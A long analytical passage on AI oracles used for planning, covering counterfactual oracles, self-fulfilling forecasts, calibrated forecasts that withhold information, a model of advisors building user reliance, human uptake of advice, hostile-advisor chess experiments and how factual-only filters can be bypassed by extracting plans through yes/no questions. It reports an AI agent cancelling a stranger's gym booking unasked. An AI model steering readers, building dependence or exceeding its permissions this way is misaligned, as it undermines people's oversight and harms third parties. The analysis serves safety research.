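Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the motive in another way, with a design they call the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever sees the answer. Instead, an automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by wording the answer to influence readers.

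The oracle will give its best estimate of what happens when nobody reads the answer. For a conditional question, somebody must therefore carry out the action on the occasions when nobody reads the answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful information only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

A menu of eight makes this awkward, because the town can test only one response. It could draw one at random, carry it out without having read the table, and let the automatic system score that row. Since the table cannot affect the draw, an ordinary proper score is enough to give the oracle a reason to report every row honestly. This is Chen and colleagues' randomisation, used on only a few occasions. If the answer stays hidden 1% of the time, the town's chance of avoiding serious flooding falls by only about 0.0015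 on average. But when the answer is hidden, the council must spend ten years with a response it picked blindly, and it cannot ask another oracle for a second opinion. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out repeating the question, because the first oracle could anticipate it and give an answer that assumes people will read the second answer.

For an oracle that may only name an item from a list, the test is Armstrong and O'Rourke's comparison with a randomly chosen project. The oracle is rewarded according to how much better its choice did, and the judges can even be subjective about that. In the flood example, a second town with the same river and prospects would have to build the randomly chosen response. The oracle would then earn about 0.17 on average for naming the basin and about 0.15 for naming the levee.

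The funder pays for an extra project, and the oracle again has an interest in the results. An oracle that could write freely might also gain by damaging the comparison project, but one that can only name an item on a short list has little chance to do that.

Hiding the oracle's answers creates a further difficulty when announcing them would change the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if investors saw it. A company that would have earned 6 with a hidden forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The oracle's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not.

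### When several answers would come true

A forecast of 10.5 for that company would have been exactly right once investors had read it, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Heitzig argues that readers want this kind of answer rather than one that assumes nobody reads it.

The companies have only one such figure each, but other questions have several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Money and effort fall if the oracle announces 0.1, and everyone works harder if it announces 0.9, so either answer turns out to be right. An answer of 0.8 would also be right, but a slight disturbance would push the outcome towards 0.1 or 0.9.

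An oracle with no motive must still choose an answer, and no scoring rule for honesty determines which of three true answers it should give. The choice might depend on a habit from training or the order in which a program tries candidates, and it determines much of the founder's future. A capable system could learn to use that freedom, for instance by preferring worlds that are easier to predict.

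The flood table leaves less room to steer the choice this way, because a forecast can't change the river, but it can change what residents do. Suppose a high figure for the levee would persuade voters to fund its upkeep. Then either 0.64 or 0.56 might turn out to be correct if the oracle published it. With the basin at 0.62, the council would choose the levee if the table said 0.64 and the basin if it said 0.56, and either table could be accurate.

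To remove the oracle's choice without removing its influence, Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities, which it builds up by a fixed procedure:

1. Estimate what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, and put that figure in the set.
2. Estimate what would happen if people read any part of the current set and acted on it, and add those figures.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears, adding any value that the figures approach without reaching.

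The oracle has nothing to select, because the procedure determines the whole answer. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set exists. However a reader narrows that set down, the resulting probability will still lie inside it. If announcements make no difference, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

Answering with a set is less precise. In Heitzig's formula for the founder's case, her chance is 0.4 if the oracle stays silent. The smallest set then covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because, starting from silence, her chance would fall towards 0.1. A more even-handed version includes every self-fulfilling figure and runs from 0.10 to 0.90. That range reflects how much depends on confidence, but it gives the founder little help in deciding whether to continue.

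Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision, so whoever designs the procedure has some discretion. The procedure also depends on estimates of how people would react to answers that the oracle never gives, and only the estimate for the answer it does give can be checked against what happens. Heitzig lists this as an open question. It is the same problem as the untested branch, but with announcements instead of actions. A predictor that could distort those estimates could still influence the set.

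### Accurate figures that still steer

Even without self-fulfilling answers, a forecaster can influence a decision by choosing how much to reveal. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor wants a conviction from a judge who wants a just verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

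With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation leads to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The test flags 60% of all defendants, and the judge convicts everyone flagged, though only half of them are guilty. The judge knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly. As Kamenica and Gentzkow explain, the laws of probability fix only the average of the judge's beliefs, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or the original 0.3.

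An oracle that reports a probability of guilt could replace the test. If it reports 0.5 for the flagged defendants and 0 for the rest, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that half the defendants it gives 0.5 are guilty. An oracle that reports 1 for every guilty defendant and 0 for every innocent one is also perfectly calibrated. The judge convicts twice as many people with the first oracle, but the auditor cannot tell from calibration alone which oracle is withholding information.

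A proper scoring rule gives the better-informed oracle a higher score, 1.00 rather than 0.85 under the rule from the two-action example. But an auditor who sees only the 0.85 cannot tell whether the oracle is withholding information or lacks it.

Two papers from 2025 study people who design predictors with this freedom in mind. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) gives a simpler example of the same ambiguity. Half of all cases have a 0.3 chance of some event and half have a 0.9 chance. A predictor that forecasts 0.3 for the first half and 0.9 for the second is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always forecasts 0.6. If readers act only on forecasts of 0.6 or more, they act in half the cases with the first predictor and in every case with the second. If they act only on forecasts of 0.7 or more, they never act with the second.

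Feng and Tang then allow a small average error. In their basic case, the designer's best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and stays accurate in the middle. They also construct a case in which the designer's aims differ from the reader's, yet the reader does better when the designer has some room for error than under perfect calibration.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, show that the designer does not need to know the true probabilities in advance. Their algorithm uses past data to look for the predictor that best serves the designer, provided its forecasts are right on average across the cases in which they lead a reader to take a given action. Readers who follow such forecasts could not have done better by adopting a rule such as "whenever the forecast favours planting wheat, plant barley". With a single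 reader, the designer does as well as one who knew the true probabilities and had the same predictors to choose from.

Tang and colleagues have benign uses in mind, such as a government that wants farmers to grow a wider variety of crops, but the mathematics is the same for a designer with worse aims. "No regret" compares the reader's actions only with other ways of using the forecasts they received. It leaves out the forecasts a more open predictor would have given.

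A menu makes this kind of steering particularly hard to notice. Suppose many towns consult the same oracle. A levee has a 0.80 chance of preventing serious flooding in the half with firm soil and a 0.40 chance in the other half, while a basin has a 0.62 chance everywhere. If the oracle knows each town's soil but reports the average of 0.60 for every levee, its forecasts are calibrated and every town builds a basin. If it instead reported each town's actual chance, the firm-soil towns would build levees, and the average chance of preventing serious flooding would rise from 0.62 to 0.71. A scoring rule based on observed results could not detect the difference, because no town builds a levee.

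### Who has made the choice

One way to decide who made the choice is to hold the facts, the menu and everyone else's conduct fixed, and ask who could still have changed what the town builds. By this test, an oracle that simply maximises its score chooses less than it seems to. In the two-action example, such an oracle could only answer B under the scoring rule, so the person who wrote the rule chose B, presumably without meaning to.

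| Arrangement | Who settles the action |
|---|---|
| One score-seeking oracle, with a score only for the action taken | The scoring designer, by accident |
| Random choice with weighted scores | The reader, except when the draw picks a lower-ranked action |
| Scores that depend on a sealed survey | The reader |
| Boutilier's compensation for a known stake | The reader, except near a threshold if the estimate of the stake is wrong |
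| Shares in the project, or a random comparison project | The oracle selects, for a goal that the designer or judge sets |
| Competing predictors that care only about their scores | The reader |
| Counterfactual oracle | The reader, or the draw when the answer stays hidden |
| Several self-fulfilling answers and no rule for picking one | The oracle |
| Set-valued answers | The reader if the ranges overlap, within limits that the designer sets |
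| Calibrated forecasts that leave out relevant knowledge | Whoever decides what the forecasts reveal |

In the set-valued case, the council must make a decision that the best-branch rule had made for it. If the levee's range is 0.56 to 0.64 and the basin's figure is 0.62, the rule can't rank them, because the basin's figure falls inside the levee's range. A cautious council would compare the lower ends and build the basin. A hopeful one would compare the upper ends, build the levee and campaign for its upkeep.

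When the forecasts are calibrated, either the designer or the oracle may have steered the choice. If the oracle's makers left the soil surveys out of the training data, they steered the towns towards basins, whatever their reasons. If the oracle had the surveys but had learned to average over them, the oracle steered the towns. Either way, the council sees 0.60 beside the levee. The council could learn more by asking separately for the levee's chance on firm soil and on soft soil.

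## Whether people adopt the best-looking branch

If an oracle biases its figures in favor of the levee but the council ignores the table, the bias has no effect. The claim that the oracle has planned for the town therefore depends on people following the best-branch rule, and how closely they follow it varies a great deal.

### Binding markets and plain advice

A few organisations have committed to following conditional forecasts. MetaDAO, a service on the Solana blockchain, runs decision markets for online organisations that hold money and vote through software. Traders bet on what an organisation's token will be worth if a proposal passes and if it fails. According to Alea Research, the higher price alone determines whether the proposal passes. This is the best-branch rule applied to two options, and it has the scoring problems of decision markets.

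Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have used the service ("futarchy" is Hanson's name for government by such markets). It also describes a threshold of a 3% spread between the two average prices, which favours leaving things as they are. If the flood council had already planned a levee and applied a similar rule, the basin would only just displace it, because 0.62 is 3.3% above 0.60, whereas a report of 0.61 would not be enough.

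In 2025 MetaDAO approved a launchpad that lets new organisations be governed by markets from the start. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* presents this as a way to avoid the difficulty of moving an existing organisation off its old voting system. Organisations often commit only partially, though. Blockworks notes that Jito and Drift, two well-known projects with some form of governance on MetaDAO, also have pages on a platform where token holders vote. The market seems to bind them only on the proposals they send to it.

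Other institutions let people disagree with a recommendation but make it harder to do so. Judges in Virginia must give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, report that about 80% of sentences have stayed within the guidelines since 2000. A council with full discretion can read the flood table, remember the village upstream of the basin, and build the levee without explaining its choice.

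### A model of growing reliance

A council can also move along this range. It might have its engineers check the oracle's first table line by line, give the fifth a quick look and accept the tenth unread. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a mathematical model of this drift. The model tracks one number, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round has three steps:

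1. The advisor sends a message.
2. With probability ε, the person does what the message directs. Otherwise the person does what they would have done anyway.
3. Reliance changes before the next round:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, η is how strongly the message builds it, and 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow. The advisor ranges from a boxed oracle whose words change nothing, at ε = 0, to what is in effect an agent acting through a person, at ε = 1.

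Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and the council starts with no reliance. After successive messages, ε is 0.10, 0.185, 0.257 and 0.319. It passes one half by the tenth message and levels off at η/(η + δ), or two thirds. If reliance never faded, ε would approach 1.

Whether an advisor would send such messages depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that people rate each message, and that those who already rely on the advisor rate the same answer α × ε higher. A flattering or habit-forming answer builds reliance, but it is slightly less useful than a plainly helpful answer, which builds none, so its immediate approval is lower by *c*. The advisor weights approval in the next round by γ, which measures its patience.

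If reliance doesn't fade, one habit-forming message to a person with no reliance costs *c* once and earns αη in every later round. It pays when

γ × αη ÷ (1 − γ) > *c*, which is the same as γ > *c* ÷ (αη + *c*).

With α = 1 and both *c* and η at 0.1, the threshold for γ is one half. An advisor with γ = 0.45 does best by always answering plainly. One with γ = 0.55 does best by sending two habit-forming messages, which raise ε to 0.19, and answering plainly from then on. It stops there because each further message would raise ε by less. A more patient advisor stops later, when ε reaches about 0.89 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.99 for γ = 0.99.

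The length of the relationship matters in the same way. In Oberman's best-known case (α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95), a habit-forming message in the first round reduces reward by 0.1. Over a session of fifteen rounds, the later gains add up to 0.097, so the best policy never includes such a message. With the same advisor and the same reward, a sixteenth round brings the gains to 0.102, and the best policy does include one.

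The result depends on the approval bonus. If α is zero, the advisor has no reason to build reliance, however patient it is. LawZero's consequence-invariant training would rule out such a reward, since readers' approval is a consequence of the answer. So the model describes the danger of an oracle trained on ratings much better than it describes the Scientist AI. Reliance might still grow if the oracle were usually right, but nobody would have aimed for it.

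### What a cap and a short memory protect

Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can still guarantee, whatever the advisor says. In the simplest example, the person values task A at 1 and task B at 0, and without advice would always choose A. If an advisor pushes B, the person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. If the advisor recommends A every time, the person gets the full 1 in practice, but the guarantee is still 1 − ε because they could not fully resist if the advice changed.

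A safety check at launch gives no lasting protection. Testers might confirm that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε, but every message passes that test automatically, and ε goes on rising after the testers have left. Oberman finds that two other safeguards do some good:

- A cap that holds ε below a fixed level limits the guarantee that the person loses. In the A-and-B example, a cap of 0.1 limits the loss to 0.1 per round. Unless the cap is very tight, the advisor still gains by building reliance up to it.
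- A reset that wipes the relationship every few rounds removes the motive to build reliance, provided the period is short enough (fifteen rounds in the example). It does less for a trusting person who starts each session with a high ε, or when one session is enough to build a strong rapport.

Neither caps nor resets can reverse what has already happened. Suppose that a hostile advisor recommends every year that a town flood the village upstream, that the village can be lost only once, and that a cap holds ε at 0.1. The chance that the village is still there after 20 years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Resets also don't restore skills that people have lost through disuse, a loss the model leaves out. And the people in the institution that enforces a cap may be using the advisor themselves.

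### Where a menu departs from the model

The people in this model either obey a message or act as if they had never read it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who hears an unexpected turn recommended, infers that there is traffic ahead, and takes a different route of their own. The model omits that response, which may be the usual response to a menu. For example, a council that reads 0.62 for the basin and 0.60 for the levee can see that the two are nearly equal and choose the cheaper one, using the table without following the best-branch rule.

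The paper's supplement shows that a reader who reasons this way can guarantee at least as much as one who does not, so the model's upper limits on the loss still hold. The two readers are equally well off at ε = 0 and ε = 1. It is an open question whether the reasoning reader's guarantee falls steadily between those values.

The central lemma, that more reliance never weakens the advisor or strengthens the person, assumes that the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done, a condition Oberman calls "Echo". This is realistic for a chatbot that can write any text, but a fixed menu may leave out some of the person's options. Suppose the council, left to itself, would have bought out the houses nearest the river, but the menu doesn't include a buyout. An oracle whose goal was the buyout couldn't recommend it, and a council that relied more on the oracle would be less likely to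 do it. So with a fixed menu, more reliance can leave an oracle with less power to achieve its goal. A cap still limits the loss, because the proof of that limit doesn't use Echo.

Oberman also assumes that reliance depends on how habit-forming the messages are, not on how good the advice is. This is deliberate, because the aim is a worst-case guarantee, but it means the model can't predict how much a real council would rely on an accurate oracle or a poor one.

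### Judges and risk scores

Some of the best field evidence comes from courts. In July 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, larceny and fraud offences. A box on the cover sheet showed the judge whether a defendant was in the lowest-risk quarter, for whom the state recommended probation or another lighter punishment.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise much alike. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced sentencing, but courts diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time, the opposite of the drift in Oberman's example. They could ignore the recommendation without writing a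 justification, because a sentence in the ordinary range still counted as compliant. That may partly explain why they followed the recommendation less often than they followed the guidelines themselves.

Judges tended to depart from the score in favor of young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they tend to score badly, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Following the score in every case would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it actually rose by 4. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. Interviews with the judges suggest that a low score gives them some political cover if a released defendant commits another crime, which is a reason to follow the score that has little to do with its accuracy.

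A randomised trial in Utah allows a cleaner estimate. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges decided from a written file, without a hearing, whether to release each person without cash bail. For about half of the defendants, chosen at random, the file included a risk assessment and a recommendation. The researchers also know what the assessment instrument would have recommended for the others, so the percentages below can be calculated from their counts.

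| Recommendation | Judge agreed when the recommendation was hidden | Judge agreed when it was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Do not release without cash bail | 85% | 84% |

The stricter recommendations had almost no effect, because judges would have made the same decisions anyway. The lenient ones changed the decision in 8 cases in 100. In Oberman's terms, ε is about 0.10 for advice to release, from solving 0.28 = (1 − ε) × 0.20 + ε, and roughly zero for advice not to release. A reader who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that judges obeyed the stricter recommendations and resisted the lenient ones.

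Judges may have good reasons to disagree with a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of an earlier trial of the same instrument, the law required judges to consider a person's ties to the community as well as the risks, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Judges could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

More importantly, a risk score covers only one action, whereas a menu of conditional forecasts covers each option. Imai and colleagues explain that the score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, not what bail would change. It is as if the oracle had given the flood council only the 0.20 chance for "change nothing", and a separate rule had then recommended building something. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would reoffend either way. Bail would stop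 others from reoffending, and would cause still others to reoffend. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that account for outcomes under each decision, which would be much closer to the town's table. They describe the framework but don't build a score for any court, so it remains unknown whether judges would follow one more readily.

### Experiments on taking advice

Laboratory studies can separate agreement from influence by asking people to choose before they see any advice. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people made a visual judgement, then saw advice from another person or a computer algorithm. The advice contradicted them on 36% of trials, and they changed their minds on 30% of those. Their final choices therefore matched the advice on about 75% of all trials, although the advice had changed their choice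 on only about 11%. They changed their minds more often when the task was hard and when their first choice was wrong, which is a sensible way to use advice.

If a council choosing among eight responses followed its table in 30% of cases and otherwise chose at random, the table would contribute on average only about 0.32 bits of information to each choice, out of a maximum of 3.

How often people follow an AI's advice depends heavily on their skill. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), an AI advised people playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Experienced players accepted 6.4% of its suggested moves and 3.4% of its suggested messages. Novices accepted more, and the advice seems to have helped them. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated before the end, when three or four would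 be typical. A town with no engineers of its own might follow the oracle more often than a city with a large water department.

The advisor's skill also matters. Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024), in *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents’ Advice?*, had people play ten games of Connect Four. On each turn the players proposed a move, saw an AI's advice and then moved. With a highly trained AI they soon relied on the advice uncritically, and their own improvement levelled off. With less trained AIs they relied on it too little. Half the players saw categorical advice and half saw probabilistic advice, but the format made no difference to their choices. This last result is probably the most useful for the planning question, because it suggests that replacing a named option with probabilities may not make readers more independent, though the evidence comes from one simple game.

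These studies mostly measure responses to recommendations. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) examines predictions instead, using versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a person takes either the first box alone or both boxes. The second box holds a small sure gain, and the contents of the first depend on an earlier prediction of the person's choice. Across several scenarios, people gave up the sure gain in 10.6% of choices when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. Evidently, a prediction can shift behaviour without recommending anything. However, these predictions were about what people would choose rather than what would follow from each option.

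A person can also be right to refuse the top-ranked branch if its ranking assumes later actions they can't or won't take. A chess engine rates each move assuming near-perfect play afterwards, which ordinary players can't manage. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to estimate which moves work out best for a player of a given strength. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, replacing some of the players' moves with the model's choices improved the results of weak and middling players, and did as well as the engine's choices for strong ones. Because the assistant could override moves, the study didn't test whether players would have accepted its choices. For the town, it matters whether 0.62 assumes the maintenance the basin ought to get or the maintenance this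 council will pay for.

Adoption rates in these studies range from 3.4%, for messages suggested to experienced Diplomacy players, to almost unquestioning reliance on a strong game-playing program, so they don't provide a single figure for the planning argument. The best-branch rule seems to describe people reasonably well when they can't judge the options and have seen the adviser succeed, but poorly when they are experienced and have aims of their own.

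An experiment closer to the town's case would be easy to design. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious people, with AI support for some of them. Researchers could adapt this task by showing a predicted outcome for each exercise, recommending none, and counting how often participants chose the one with the highest figure. Randomly changing which exercise had the highest figure would show how much the table itself influenced their choices.

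### Advisers who may want the reader to lose

A council might also doubt that the oracle's advice is meant to help. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, including Armstrong, 2020) proposes studying this problem with chess. A player receives advice from an oracle that is far stronger at chess. The advice may be meant to make the player win or lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The odds are bad enough that the player would do worse by always following the advice than by always ignoring it.

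The experimenters would train four AIs, together or in stages: the player, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent. They would mainly measure how low the chance of a friendly oracle must fall before the player ignores all advice. A threshold of 20% would be more encouraging for people using a powerful oracle than one of 40%. To tell whether the player was using the advice, the experimenters could make it commit to a move first and then let it choose only between that move and the oracle's suggestions.

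A player who can't judge advice at all may still do well to follow it. If one of *N* doors hides a prize and the oracle knows which, following its advice beats guessing whenever the chance that the oracle is friendly exceeds 1/*N*, or 12.5% with eight doors. The flood menu requires more trust in the oracle, because most of the options are fairly good. Suppose a friendly oracle would name the basin and a hostile one "change nothing". Following the advice then beats a random pick only if the chance that the oracle is friendly is above about 65%. If the council would have built the levee without advice, the threshold is about 95%. But a hostile oracle might well choose a less conspicuous option. Miller and colleagues expect hostile chess oracles to avoid obvious blunders and suggest moves that look good until the opponent exploits them several turns later.

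Volunteers later tried something similar with human advisers. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, three stronger players advised a weak player against a computer. One adviser was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. At one point that liar made up a threat to his queen to steer him away from the move all the advisers thought was best. The threat turned out to be real, so following the liar's advice saved his game.

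The organiser ran only two games, and the second, with a beginner as the player, ended in a loss. The skill gap in the first was also modest, and the liars spent much of the game giving good advice to gain trust. The winner said he had judged moves instead of people, and had found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. He could look at the board and see roughly where a suggestion would leave him. A council that sees 0.62 beside the basin has nothing similar to examine unless it asks for the rainfall, soil and cost estimates behind it and has someone who can check them.

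## What a factual-only filter protects once conditionals are allowed

A council that cannot check its oracle's forecasts might adopt a factual-only filter for safety. The filter bars questions such as "What should we do about flooding?", so the oracle never recommends anything. But it allows every question behind the flood table, and the table leads the council to the storage basin just as a recommendation would.

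### The collapse argument

Suppose the oracle could answer "should" questions, and did so by applying the council's own goal. Let *A* be the list of possible actions, *O*(*a*) the outcome the oracle predicts for action *a*, and *U* the council's rating of outcomes. The oracle would then recommend

the action *a* in *A* with the largest *U*(*O*(*a*)).

The filter bars that question, but the council can still ask for *O*(*a*) for every *a* in *A*, apply *U* itself and choose the action with the largest result, which will be the same action. On this argument, once people may ask conditional questions, the rule against "should" questions changes only who makes the last comparison, and the town still builds the same thing.

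The two procedures agree only if they use the same list and the same goal, and if the reports cover everything the goal depends on. These conditions hold when the council cares only about staying dry. If it also cares about the village upstream of the basin, an oracle free to make recommendations might weigh the village against the flood risk and recommend the levee, using weights the council had not chosen. An oracle that answers only conditional questions gives one figure for flooding and another for the village, and leaves the weighing to the council. The collapse argument is therefore strongest when the goal is a single measurable quantity, and much weaker when people disagree about the goal.

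Tighter control of the wording does not help much. LawZero's predictor has a kind of factual-only filter in its grammar, because Bengio and colleagues let it take only statements that are either true or false. This excludes "Red is the best color", but they add that a little context often repairs such a statement, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". A similar repair turns "The basin is the best response" into "The basin has the highest ten-year chance of preventing serious flooding". Some moral questions pass too. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a particular moral principle, although it does not care about the principle.

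Defenders of the filter can reply that plain facts have always influenced decisions. The statement "The dam above the town will fail this week" contains no recommendation or comparison, yet it would probably make most residents leave by evening, so it is unfair to blame conditional questions for letting influence in. This reply seems right, but if the filter never limited influence, its defenders have to say what it does limit.

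### Three grades of question

What a factual-only filter protects depends on how much of the search for an action the question leaves to the oracle. Factual questions fall into three grades by this measure, and a filter that only rejects questions containing the word "should" would admit all three.

| | Plain fact | Menu question | Open search question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Will the dam fail this week? | If we build the basin, how likely is the town to avoid serious flooding? | Is there a plan under 1,000 characters that would give the town a 0.9 chance of avoiding serious flooding? |
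| Who searches for actions | The reader, after hearing the answer | The people who wrote the list | The oracle |
| Who supplies the goal | The reader | The reader, by choosing what to ask and how to rank the answers | The questioner, inside the question |
| Actions within reach | Whatever the reader thinks of | The eight on the list | About 10¹⁵⁰⁵ possible texts |

When the oracle reports a plain fact, it does not assess any response to it. Everyone can use the news that the dam will fail because they know what to do about it, but only someone who understands river channels can use the news that the river carries more silt than it did ten years ago. A good engineer could work out the whole flood table from enough plain facts about rainfall, soil and pumps, without asking any conditional questions. Letting the oracle answer menu questions as well mostly saves people work.

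Open search is a larger step, because the question "Is there a plan that would achieve this?" names no action, so nobody has read the options beforehand. The question is still factual, since such a plan either exists or doesn't. The last figure in the table comes from an alphabet of 32 symbols, which allows 32¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 characters.

You can't tell from a single menu question who wrote the menu. The council's engineers may have drawn up eight projects over several months, or a program may have generated eight million in an hour and asked about each one. In the second case, the program does the searching and the oracle still only predicts, but the council loses the advantage of a list that people have read.

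### Reading out a plan with yes/no answers

A "yes" to an open search question looks harmless, because it doesn't tell the council what the plan is. The council can get the whole plan by asking more questions of the same type:

1. Ask whether any text of up to 1,000 characters describes a plan that would give the town at least a 0.9 chance of avoiding serious flooding if the council carried it out. If the answer is no, stop.
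2. Ask whether any such plan begins with one of the first 16 symbols of the alphabet. If so, keep those 16. If not, keep the other 16.
3. Halve the remaining symbols in the same way until one is left, which takes five questions in all.
4. Write that symbol down and repeat the process for the next position, asking only about plans that begin with the text found so far.

Spelling out a 1,000-character plan takes 5,000 questions, five per character, with blanks filling the end of a shorter plan. Every answer is a fact, and the oracle writes none of the plan itself. A council that wants the best plan, rather than any plan that reaches 0.9, can first use about seven more questions to find the highest chance any plan offers, to two decimal places. It then has the action that Karnofsky's program was meant to report, the best one on a list of all possible actions.

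Finding something can often be reduced to deciding whether it exists. Suppose five guards have strengths of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a commander wants to split them between a north gate and a south gate so that both gates have equal strength. An adviser will say only whether such a split is possible. The commander first asks whether one exists, and the adviser says yes. The commander then puts guard 3 at the north gate and asks whether guard 5 can join (yes), then guard 6 (no, so 6 goes south), then guard 8 (yes). Guard 10 goes south, which gives each gate a strength of 16. The commander now has the full arrangement, though the adviser never described it. With 100 guards, about 100 answers are enough to find one arrangement among more than 10³⁰.

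Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction. It works for all NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. An oracle that reliably answers open search questions must therefore be able to find plans, whatever it prints. It has to cover the possible plans, predict their outcomes and compare those outcomes with a goal, and its answers then select one plan. At this grade the oracle is a planner, because the council only has to carry out the plan.

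The goal came from the question, so this does not show that the oracle has a goal of its own. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes agency as explicit when someone wraps a model in a loop that keeps prompting it until a task is done, so that the drive is engineered and visible. The 5,000-question loop fits that description fairly well. Anyone who reads the code can see the goal, but they can't see how the oracle searched.

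In LawZero's design, a single question might be enough to obtain a plan. The system can return the Explainer's statements along with the number, and Bengio and colleagues compare these statements to a good sketch of a mathematical proof, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture. The most convincing reason to believe that a plan exists is the plan itself, so the council might receive the plan with the first "yes", and a rule that covered only questions would not prevent this.

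### Wrong answers and unwanted plans

A real oracle would make mistakes, and the loop is fragile. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all 5,000 are right is below 1%. The council tends to discover a wrong "yes", because it eventually reaches a point where no continuation works. A wrong "no" is much harder to catch, since checking it requires searching every plan with that beginning. An oracle that wanted to steer the council could deny that plans it disliked existed, much as it could underrate actions that nobody will take.

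If every answer is correct, the oracle cannot influence which plan is chosen, because the loop always produces the alphabetically first plan that meets the threshold. But alphabetical order has nothing to do with quality, and that plan might keep the town dry by sending the river through the next town. The council would notice this if it were plainly described, but Armstrong's worry about plans that people cannot interpret still applies.

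A recent incident shows how a search can find options its user never considered. *AI Safety*, drawing on ABC News reports, describes an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person in the queue, which moved its user up to third. He had not told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not restore the booking.

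An oracle could not itself have cancelled the reservation. But the unwanted option came from the search, and an open search question about the waiting list might well have produced the same one. Someone writing a menu of ways to get into the class would probably have listed calling the gym, trying another session and waiting.

### Fact mode and questions about agents

Fornasiere and colleagues make the most concrete proposal for such a filter. They expect that access to the Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated because people could misuse it, but they think a safe public interface is feasible. They are optimistic that fact mode and the ban on questions about agents' behaviour may be enough. A second copy of the system would screen out questions that broke the ban, along with any whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

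Without the rule about agents, a factual-only filter would admit requests for advice that look like questions of fact, such as "What would the country's best flood engineer advise this town to do?" The answer is a fact about the engineer, but it is also a recommendation, and the town gets it without supplying a list of actions. To answer, the oracle has to reproduce the engineer's search.

The same paper gives "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" as an example of a question the system could answer impartially. But a policy such as a carbon tax works only if drivers, households and companies change what they do, so a strict ban on questions about agents would rule out the paper's own example. Another example asks whether steering left would avoid hitting a child who is crossing the road, which depends partly on where the child runs.

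The flood table would have the same problem. The levee's 0.60 depends on the assumption that voters will pay for repairs, and the 0.33 for clearing debris each year is largely a forecast of whether work crews will turn up. Under a strict ban, the council could still ask how likely the river is to rise above a wall of a given height, but could ask very little about policy.

The most natural way to reconcile the two passages is probably to apply the ban only to the public. The paper raises the emissions question when it describes what the system could do, and states the ban when it describes what the public may ask. On this reading, a government with licensed access could ask about carbon taxes, so the ban would give no protection where conditional forecasts matter most.

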